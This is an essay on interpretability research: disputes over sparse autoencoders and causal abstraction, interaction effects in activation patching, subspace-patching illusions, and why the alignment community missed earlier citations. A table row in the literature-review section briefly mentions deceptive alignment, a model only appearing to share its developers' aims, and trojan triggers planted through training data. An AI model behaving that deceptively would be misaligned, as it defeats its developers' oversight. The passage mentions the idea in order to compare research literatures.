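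The sharpest technical disagreement is now about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe as a pair of functions. An encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from the list. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the features' absolute values),

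where a larger λ (lambda) pushes more features towards zero. The appeal is that researchers don't have to guess in advance which concepts a model uses. With distributed alignment search, they have to start from a high-level model.

Potts half-jokingly describes the dispute as a feud between supporters of the two approaches, and gives arguments against both. Potts isn't neutral, having helped develop distributed alignment search and AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

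Potts objects to sparse autoencoders partly because their reconstructions are never exact and get worse when fewer features are allowed to be active. Potts also objects that the features aren't unique. A concept might appear as one feature with a value of 4 or as two features with values of 2, and the penalty in the formula is the same for both. Training is also expensive. Potts estimates that the computing for Gemma Scope, a large public set of sparse autoencoders, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. Potts thinks the field committed to the method in 2024 before it had much evidence, then abandoned it just as abruptly in 2025.

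The case against causal methods is that researchers often try swaps at every possible location, and a large network has so many directions that a powerful search can find one that fits almost any hypothesis, even if the network's weights are random. Swaps also need carefully matched pairs of inputs, and the choice of pairs may favour the hypothesis. Potts's main remedy is to test whether the result carries over to new inputs, because structure found in random networks generally doesn't.

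The disagreement only partly follows the division between the communities. Mueller and colleagues call sparse autoencoders correlational but treat them as an established part of mechanistic interpretability because sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Potts considers the distinction between causal and correlational methods unhelpful because a researcher can use almost any method causally. For example, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it is an intervention.

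Potts also thinks that earlier work on sparse autoencoders has been neglected. Subramanian and colleagues used them in 2017 to find interpretable features in word vectors, about six years before alignment researchers made the method popular for language models.

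## What mediation and abstraction theory reveal about patching experiments

Failing to cite earlier work denies its authors credit, and it does more harm if that work would have kept later researchers from making a mistake. Activation patching is a good test case. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the statistical theory of mediation to work out what a patching experiment measures, and found that researchers had been counting a component's interactions with the rest of the network as part of its own effect.

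### The interaction inside a patching score

Restoring a component's clean activation in the corrupted run and removing it from the clean run can give effects of different sizes. To measure both, we need four runs: clean, corrupted, and one patched in each direction. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so

removal effect = restoring effect + interaction.

In the earlier network with Y = A + B + 2AB, these effects are 1 and 3 for A, so the interaction is 2. Restoring A and B separately and adding the results leaves out this interaction, giving 2 instead of the total effect of 4.

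The equation is only arithmetic and holds for any network. The more informative part of the paper explains why we should expect interactions in transformers and how large they can be. The residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine the component's output with this bypass in nonlinear ways. If *d* is the change in the component between the two inputs and *b* is the change in everything that bypasses it, then

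interaction = *d* × (average curvature of the later computation) × *b*.

For vectors, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives. In the small network, both changes are 1 and the relevant second derivative is 2, so the interaction is again 2. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoring effect the pure indirect effect, whereas Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the restoring effect. Their claim that the natural indirect effect contains an interaction is therefore true of their definition but not of Pearl's. Their statement that interaction "has been present in every activation patching study" is overstated, because their own derivation shows that causal tracing measures the restoring effect, which contains no interaction.

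The restoring effect isn't independent of the rest of the network either, because its size depends on which input we call "corrupted".

### Different rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two inputs differ in one word. For the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues had. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

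These correlations cover all the heads, including many that have little effect and whose ranking may be mostly noise. The results for individual heads are more convincing. The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of sentences, with ranks out of 144. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Restoring effect (rank) | Removal effect (rank) | Interaction |
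|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |

A researcher who only removed heads would conclude that head 9.6, one of the three main name movers, harms the model. One who only restored heads would overlook head 8.6, which has the largest removal effect.

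Using more similar sentences makes the rankings agree, but it can hide part of the mechanism. If the researcher only swaps the names, both sentences still contain a repeated name, so the experiment reveals little about how the model detects repetition. With this swap, all four induction heads, including head 5.5, drop out of the 26 heads with the largest removal effects.

Researchers also test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method could therefore do well on these models but fail on a trained one.

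### Interactions between groups

Components also interact when researchers patch several at once. Removing the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by about 1.1 when the circuit is removed.

The same problem affects MLP layers. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a date range with a later year, removing MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.37 and removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the 0.89 total of the separate effects, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

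Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interactions and using them as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them. A large interaction indicates that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the network, and that a ranking of single components may miss part of the mechanism. Measuring the interaction for one component takes only one extra patched run, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test.

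The diagnostic is also less specific than they suggest. They describe a negative interaction as the sign of backup compensation, and the four backup heads that behave most like name movers do have one. But when they removed the name movers, three of those four had almost the same effect as before. Head 11.2, the backup head that changed most, went from harming the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, although its interaction was close to zero. A head's interaction shows that context matters, but not which other heads are responsible, so researchers still need group experiments like those of Wang and colleagues in 2022.

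### Earlier warnings

Statisticians had known about these interactions for years. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their decomposition from a 2013 paper by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who built on Robins and Greenland's 1992 work. They also cite a 2005 paper by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on how hard it is to isolate one path when a variable lies both on that path and on a route around the mediator. Epidemiologists also had examples of effects that change sign, as head 11.2's does. In one study, drinking alcohol appeared to cause a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

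However, much of the literature on multiple mediators would have been less useful. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* deals with cases where one mediator affects both a later mediator and the outcome. In these cases, researchers generally can't work out the later mediator's natural effects from their data, even if they have measured the earlier mediator, so they may estimate a different kind of effect instead. Researchers who study networks don't have this problem, because they can do all four runs.

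Vig and colleagues brought part of the warning into language model research in their 2020 study of gender bias. They checked the assumption of no interaction for attention heads, where it held approximately, probably because they had changed only one pronoun. Vaidyanathan and colleagues are therefore a little unfair when they write that the study assumed there was no interaction.

Researchers in the alignment community came to this warning through practice. Nanda's 2023 distinction between necessary and sufficient activations already implied it, and a year later Heimersheim and Nanda called the difference between the two directions of patching "important and underrated". They imagined a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Removing components identifies the head, the neuron and both words,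 while restoring single activations identifies only the neuron. They also warned about backup heads, and said that nobody had worked out how to judge a circuit in which some heads work against the right answer.

Mueller, who later co-wrote the interaction paper, reached a similar conclusion from the philosophy of causation in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and either rock alone would break it, neither throw counts as a cause under the test of whether the bottle would have survived without it. Similarly, removing one of two redundant components may change nothing. Mueller endorsed Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this exact kind of redundancy in a large language model.

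Mueller also described a problem that patching in both directions doesn't solve. A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A having any noticeable effect on the output. For example, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small model contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final output and found a chain from features for single numbers to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences.

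Patching researchers therefore had the main practical advice about interaction by 2024, but they lacked a standard way to measure it. VanderWeele's decomposition could have given them one from the start.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Causal abstraction had its own difficulties, which became clearer when researchers began swapping directions in a layer instead of whole components. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swapping along it has the predicted effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can find directions the network doesn't normally use.

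Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, since nothing reads it. The second is dormant: it is always 0, but the output would change if it weren't. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the swaps give:

| What we swap | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
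|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives the right answer without touching the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second passes it to the output.

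Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part in the task. Swapping along this direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. The cut shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the network, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly raised the logit difference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check, cutting the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A cut of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the other name on average. They found a misleading direction even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

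They considered another explanation, that the layer contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely, because they expected to find such directions in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted that the phenomenon would be common but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that it reflects how networks represent information and that it also occurs in ordinary activation patching.

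They also argued that the check used by Makelov and colleagues wrongly rejects good directions. In the copying network, part of the third unit's direction is also invisible to the output. If we drop that part and repeat the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, provided we leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but it brings the output back to 5. Their criticism still holds, because rescaling also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit's 1.8. The check therefore can't identify the bad direction in this network, although it did distinguish between the two directions in GPT-2.

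The two sides also disagreed about how to measure success. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues took as a failure to find any structure. They pointed out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the odds this far matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Their argument is stronger for this experiment because the model normally prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, which makes halving the logit difference a large change.

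Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so training could simply find a direction that produced the second answer. Wu and colleagues recommended training on many examples and testing on different ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done for the indirect object task.

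The two groups gave compatible practical advice. Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream and checking how the network uses any direction found there. The groups had also read each other's drafts. Makelov and colleagues thanked Geiger for objections and for help with the writing, and Wu and colleagues thanked Makelov and both his co-authors. There had been much less contact over causal scrubbing a year earlier.

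### When any map is allowed

Distributed alignment search looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a network to store information that way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

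- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can in effect act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, looks up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and after a swap chooses an activation that leads to the required output. The match then results from the map, so it provides no evidence about how the network computes its answers.

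Their experiments went beyond the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia language models on the indirect object task with an algorithm that records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map gave nearly perfect results throughout training. The results with a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

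That pattern seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admitted they couldn't justify this intuition formally. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but a perfect score is meaningless if they allow every map. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

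Testing the map on names it wasn't trained on is a practical safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy was low, so the 100% score came partly from learning particular names. But the test doesn't show which maps are legitimate.

NLP researchers faced this problem around 2020, when they argued about how powerful a probe could be before it learned the task itself instead of revealing what the model encoded. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never resolved the question. Moving from probes to interventions answered a different objection, that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, but the older problem came back in a new form.

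### The cost of the separation

Reading the mediation literature earlier could have prevented one fairly specific error, that of treating a one-directional patching score as a component's own contribution and ranking or adding up components on that basis. The statistical literature contained the remedy by 2013, and the gender-bias study contained part of it by 2020. Missing it probably did the most harm in automated searches, which rank components by single scores and don't repeat the group experiments that revealed the backup heads. It did little harm to work on the best-known circuit, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues use Wang and colleagues' account of that circuit as their standard of comparison and don't overturn it.

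The division between the two communities doesn't explain that error. The ROME team cited Pearl and still patched in only one direction, while Nanda explained why the direction matters without using the statistical theory of interaction. The more important gap was between machine learning, which both communities belonged to, and epidemiology.

More reading would not have solved the harder problems, because neither literature had a practical way to find every important group among thousands of components, or a principled rule for which maps from activations to high-level variables to allow. Causal abstraction theory would have given Redwood Research a clearer account of what it was testing in 2022, but the researchers developing it were still working out when a successful swap shows how a network works.

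## Literature review among forum researchers

The Redwood author who forgot the Stanford citation admitted it under a post by Stephen Casper. Casper complained that researchers who study interpretability for AI safety often repeated academic work, and he blamed how they were organised and trained. The causal scrubbing case is a useful test of that explanation because we know more about it than about most missing citations.

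### Casper's argument

Casper began with the community's small size. Most safety-oriented interpretability research came from a few places, whose researchers knew each other personally, used the same forum and concentrated on a few approaches, such as circuits and causal scrubbing. A 2022 survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote had 21 subsections, of which only one covered circuits and only four drew substantially on the safety community's work. These counts depend on how the survey divided up the field, but they suggest that much of the field lay outside the community's usual interests.

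Casper had also often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. This is one person's recollection, and Nanda gave milder advice in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. He told beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models, which leaves plenty of time for reading.

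Which work beginners read may have mattered more than how much they read. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe tutorials that start with work from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who followed them could miss both of the 2020 papers that introduced activation patching. Nanda does warn that a later list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, isn't a comprehensive literature review.

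From these premises, Casper concluded that the community had reinvented, reframed or renamed existing work. Commenters disputed most of the examples:

| What the safety community studied | Older work that Casper compared it to | Objection in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Working out by hand what algorithm a network follows | Program synthesis, in which software writes programs to fit a task or examples | The link is possible but not obvious, and "reinventing" is far too strong a word |
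| Superposition, in which a layer represents concepts along overlapping directions | Entanglement, which machine learning researchers had studied under that name since 2012 | Working on the same topic isn't the same as making the same points with similar experiments |
| Deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims | Trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data | Deception is a vaguer category and doesn't reliably make behaviour very different |
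| A classifier that uses activations to predict when a model will say dishonest things | Self-supervised probes | – |

Casper's most specific example was an activation function that Anthropic researchers published in 2022 to reduce superposition. It makes the neurons in a layer compete with each other, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, had used a form of lateral inhibition in 2012. Casper thought the Anthropic paper made the technique seem newer than it was.

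Casper also discussed causal scrubbing, calling it an exciting way to test hypotheses. Some researchers had used it to look for parts of a network that they could scrub away, which Casper thought might not be very new because it was just a form of network compression. A commenter compared the method itself to the Stanford papers. Casper was looking for neglected academic work and had given the Redwood team feedback on the method, but didn't mention this precedent, either because Casper didn't know the papers or because they seemed too different.

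### Is reinvention bad?

One commenter thought it was normal for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Academics joke that somebody always complains about missing citations, usually to their favourite work, and with hindsight a critic can find an older version of almost anything. The commenter wanted Casper to distinguish ordinary variety within a field from isolation that wastes effort. A convincing case of wasteful isolation would include a result that one group claimed as new and the earlier paper that already contained it.

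By that standard, the lateral inhibition example is fairly good and the program synthesis example is weak. Causal scrubbing falls between them because its algorithm was new but used an operation that the Stanford group had already published.

Another reader downvoted the post because they thought reframing was valuable in itself. They argued that a new description can act as a shortcut, since people don't see every consequence of what they know, and that people learn more from working something out than from looking it up. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but thought the vocabulary of superposition had mostly caused confusion and cut researchers off from useful methods.

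Casper was more generous in a May 2023 podcast interview with Filan. Casper thought that computer scientists had probably gained richer insights from having both Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two formal descriptions of computation that turned out to be equivalent. Filan pointed out that one of the original papers on superposition discusses its relation to the older work. Casper accepted this but still wanted the community to put more effort into avoiding repetition.

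Causal scrubbing partly supports the case for reframing. Redwood treated a hypothesis as a list of harmless replacements, which led to a test that the Stanford papers of 2020 and 2021 didn't contain. But the team could have developed the same test and still cited those papers, so the benefits of a fresh approach don't justify leaving out the references.

### Complaints and absences

Academics made similar complaints on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote in 2023 that a new paper on reading and controlling models' representations ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when researchers reinvent probing. Others wrote that particular findings were not new, or that people studying large language models didn't engage with the computational linguistics literature.

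These posts show that several established researchers shared the frustration. They don't show how common the problem was, because Saphra and Wiegreffe collected examples rather than checking a sample of papers. The posts also don't compare the alignment community's record with that of other newcomers to the field.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that alignment researchers, for their part, may have mistaken academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know the discussions existed. Alignment researchers put little of their work on arXiv, where machine learning researchers normally post papers, so academics were unlikely to come across it and point out what it had missed.

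The causal scrubbing post didn't suffer from this kind of silence, since forum readers raised the Stanford work in public on two occasions.

### Why the citation was missing

Differences in vocabulary are an obvious possible explanation. Someone searching for "resampling ablation" in 2022 would probably not have found a paper on "interchange interventions". But academics had also used more than one name for the same basic operation by then. They had described it as intervening on a mediator and as an interchange intervention, and had called a version with noisy inputs causal tracing.

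Vocabulary doesn't explain much here, however. The author who replied to the complaint said the team already knew the Stanford papers well. Redwood's indirect object paper had also cited both the Stanford group and Vig and colleagues a month earlier, so the organisation knew of both literatures. At most, unfamiliar terminology may have kept the team from connecting the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues with its own method.

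The team may have looked for related work only within their own community. Their related-work section covered ablations, causal tracing and the ideas of another alignment organisation. Academics invented causal tracing, so the team didn't exclude outside work entirely. But Redwood and other alignment researchers were already using or discussing it, so the team could have compiled the list from memory and conversation. A wide search that kept only what seemed closest would have produced much the same list, so a narrow search is plausible but unproven.

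Haste is a less convincing explanation, because the team had more than three weeks between the draft and the post and revised the related-work section in that time.

The lack of referees probably mattered more. A referee who knew the Stanford papers would have asked for a comparison, and an editor could have delayed publication until the authors added one. Refereeing doesn't guarantee citation, though, since the ROME paper went through review at NeurIPS without citing the Stanford group's work.

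Weak incentives better explain why the citation stayed missing than why it was missing at first. Authors gain little from amending a post once readers have moved on, and nobody can make them do it. In February 2023, the author hoped to put the citation in a forthcoming paper and didn't mention amending the post, which suggests that the team considered references necessary in a paper but optional in a post.

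Casper's premise about junior researchers who don't read therefore fits this case badly, because at least one author had read the relevant papers and the failure came later, in the write-up. The premise about a small, close community fits better, but mainly as a guess about whose work came to mind.

### What would have caught it

The simplest check would have been for the Redwood team to compare their references with those of the indirect object paper, which shared an author with the post. That paper already cited the work missing from the post.

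Researchers without such a document could search for a description of the operation instead of its name. For causal scrubbing, they might look for papers that "replace a hidden representation with one from another input and compare the outputs". That search could have found work by both Vig and colleagues and the Stanford group, though nobody knows what the search tools of 2022 would have returned. It also wouldn't help a team that found a paper but forgot to cite it.

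Asking researchers who do related work to read a draft would also help catch forgotten papers. Geiger would almost certainly have noticed that the Stanford papers were missing. In the later dispute over subspace patching, the two sides read each other's drafts and explained in detail in their published papers where they disagree. That is encouraging, but it's one example, and those groups already knew that their work overlapped.

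The case most strongly supports amending posts. Readers had found the omission and an author had acknowledged it, so nobody needed to do more research. A dated note at the top of the related-work section would have been enough. Forum posts are easier to correct than journal articles, but the authors have to decide to do it.

Submitting to a specialist venue might also have worked. BlackboxNLP had published the 2020 negation study, so its reviewers were more likely than most to recognise the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that alignment researchers tend to prefer general machine learning conferences and their own new workshops, and that Nanda conceded this during the 2023 panel at BlackboxNLP. The Association for Computational Linguistics' preprint policy, which has since changed, also deterred some of them. Even at a specialist venue, the outcome would have depended on which reviewers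 were assigned the paper.

### Advice in 2025 and 2026

The causal scrubbing post had a related-work section, so a rule requiring one in every post would not have prevented the omission. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) describes its writer's loss of confidence in such rules. In 2022, the writer had pushed for these sections on LessWrong, where many research posts had little or no discussion of earlier work. Nanda's post about a network trained on modular arithmetic, for example, had no related-work section. Some people resisted because they felt forced to share credit with academics, and others thought the academic literature had nothing to offer them.

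By 2026 the writer had reviewed for machine learning conferences, where literature review sections are standard. Many of those sections misrepresented the papers they cited or relied only on abstracts. People who had to write one learned some names but rarely searched systematically, and language models had since made it possible to write one with even less reading. The writer now thinks that junior researchers mostly lack the skill to read papers quickly and check their own understanding, and that teaching this skill or writing literature reviews for others does more good. This is one reviewer's experience, from a post written very quickly, but it is consistent with the causal scrubbing case.

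In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (September 2025), Nanda still advised newcomers to start projects early. He told them to spend no more than a month of full-time work learning the minimum, including activation patching, and then to learn by doing research. He warned that "academic types" commonly make the mistake of reading for months before writing any code.

For more ambitious projects, however, Nanda now adds that researchers should check whether someone has already done the work, and that AI tools for literature review leave them "way less of an excuse" for not checking. Repeating an experiment on purpose is fine. This order makes sense, because a beginner who unknowingly repeats an old experiment over a few days still learns from it, while a team that publishes an old idea as new can mislead others.

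An older LessWrong post, *Literature Review for Academic Outsiders*, proposed a similar habit. Its writer reviewed a year's notes and found that ignoring earlier work was the most common failure. The post recommended doing more research when the writing gets stuck and checking the relevant literature when writing any post. Both steps happen during writing, which is when the Redwood team's citation was left out.

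AI search tools are most promising where researchers use different names for the same operation, because a keyword search can miss papers that use another name. MIDAS's *Literature Review with AI*, a chapter in an online guide to using AI in research, recommends semantic search, which matches meanings instead of exact words, when keywords fall short.

Some evidence suggests that the newer tools search better. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, reports that tools that run repeated searches consistently beat a single semantic search on both recall and precision. These tools search by keyword, meaning and citation, and use a language model to judge relevance. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. If ten relevant papers exist and a search returns 20 papers, eight of them relevant, recall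 is 80% and precision is 40%. Recall matters more to someone looking for a precedent, because they can't cite a paper the search missed, whereas discarding an irrelevant one takes only a minute.

Tay also reports that academic tools have largely stopped inventing references but still sometimes misdescribe their sources. Tay therefore recommends them for an overview of a field before reading the papers, not as a replacement for the review. A tool might find the 2021 Stanford paper but misstate how it differs from causal scrubbing, and the authors would have to read the paper to notice.

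AI reviewers have a related weakness. For its 2026 meeting, the large AI conference AAAI gave all 22,977 papers under full review an additional review written by a language model. Survey participants rated these above the human reviews on six of nine measures, including the detection of technical errors. But the AI reviews were typically weak at judging novelty, which a reviewer has to do to notice a missing precedent.

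None of this shows that alignment researchers who use AI search miss fewer precedents. Giving a current tool the causal scrubbing draft to see whether it finds the Stanford papers would not be a fair test, because later papers discuss the two methods together and the tool could find the connection there. A fair test would need a new draft whose precedents nobody has yet pointed out, or a tool without access to anything published after November 2022.

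To bring back human referees, some alignment researchers proposed a peer-reviewed journal for the field in the March 2026 announcement *An Alignment Journal*. In a later post in the series, under the same heading, the organisers wrote that forums closely scrutinise a few popular works but often leave the rest without expert review. They planned to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, and announce submissions publicly so that any researcher could volunteer to review one. With each accepted paper, a reviewer would publish a short assessment, including a description of how the paper relates to earlier work.

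Under such a system, a member of the Stanford group could have asked to review causal scrubbing. The organisers had tried the published assessments at a 2025 conference and found little conflict between reviewers and authors, but they didn't report whether the reviewers caught any missing precedents. A journal can only review what authors submit, and the Redwood team seem never to have finished the paper in which they hoped to add the citation.
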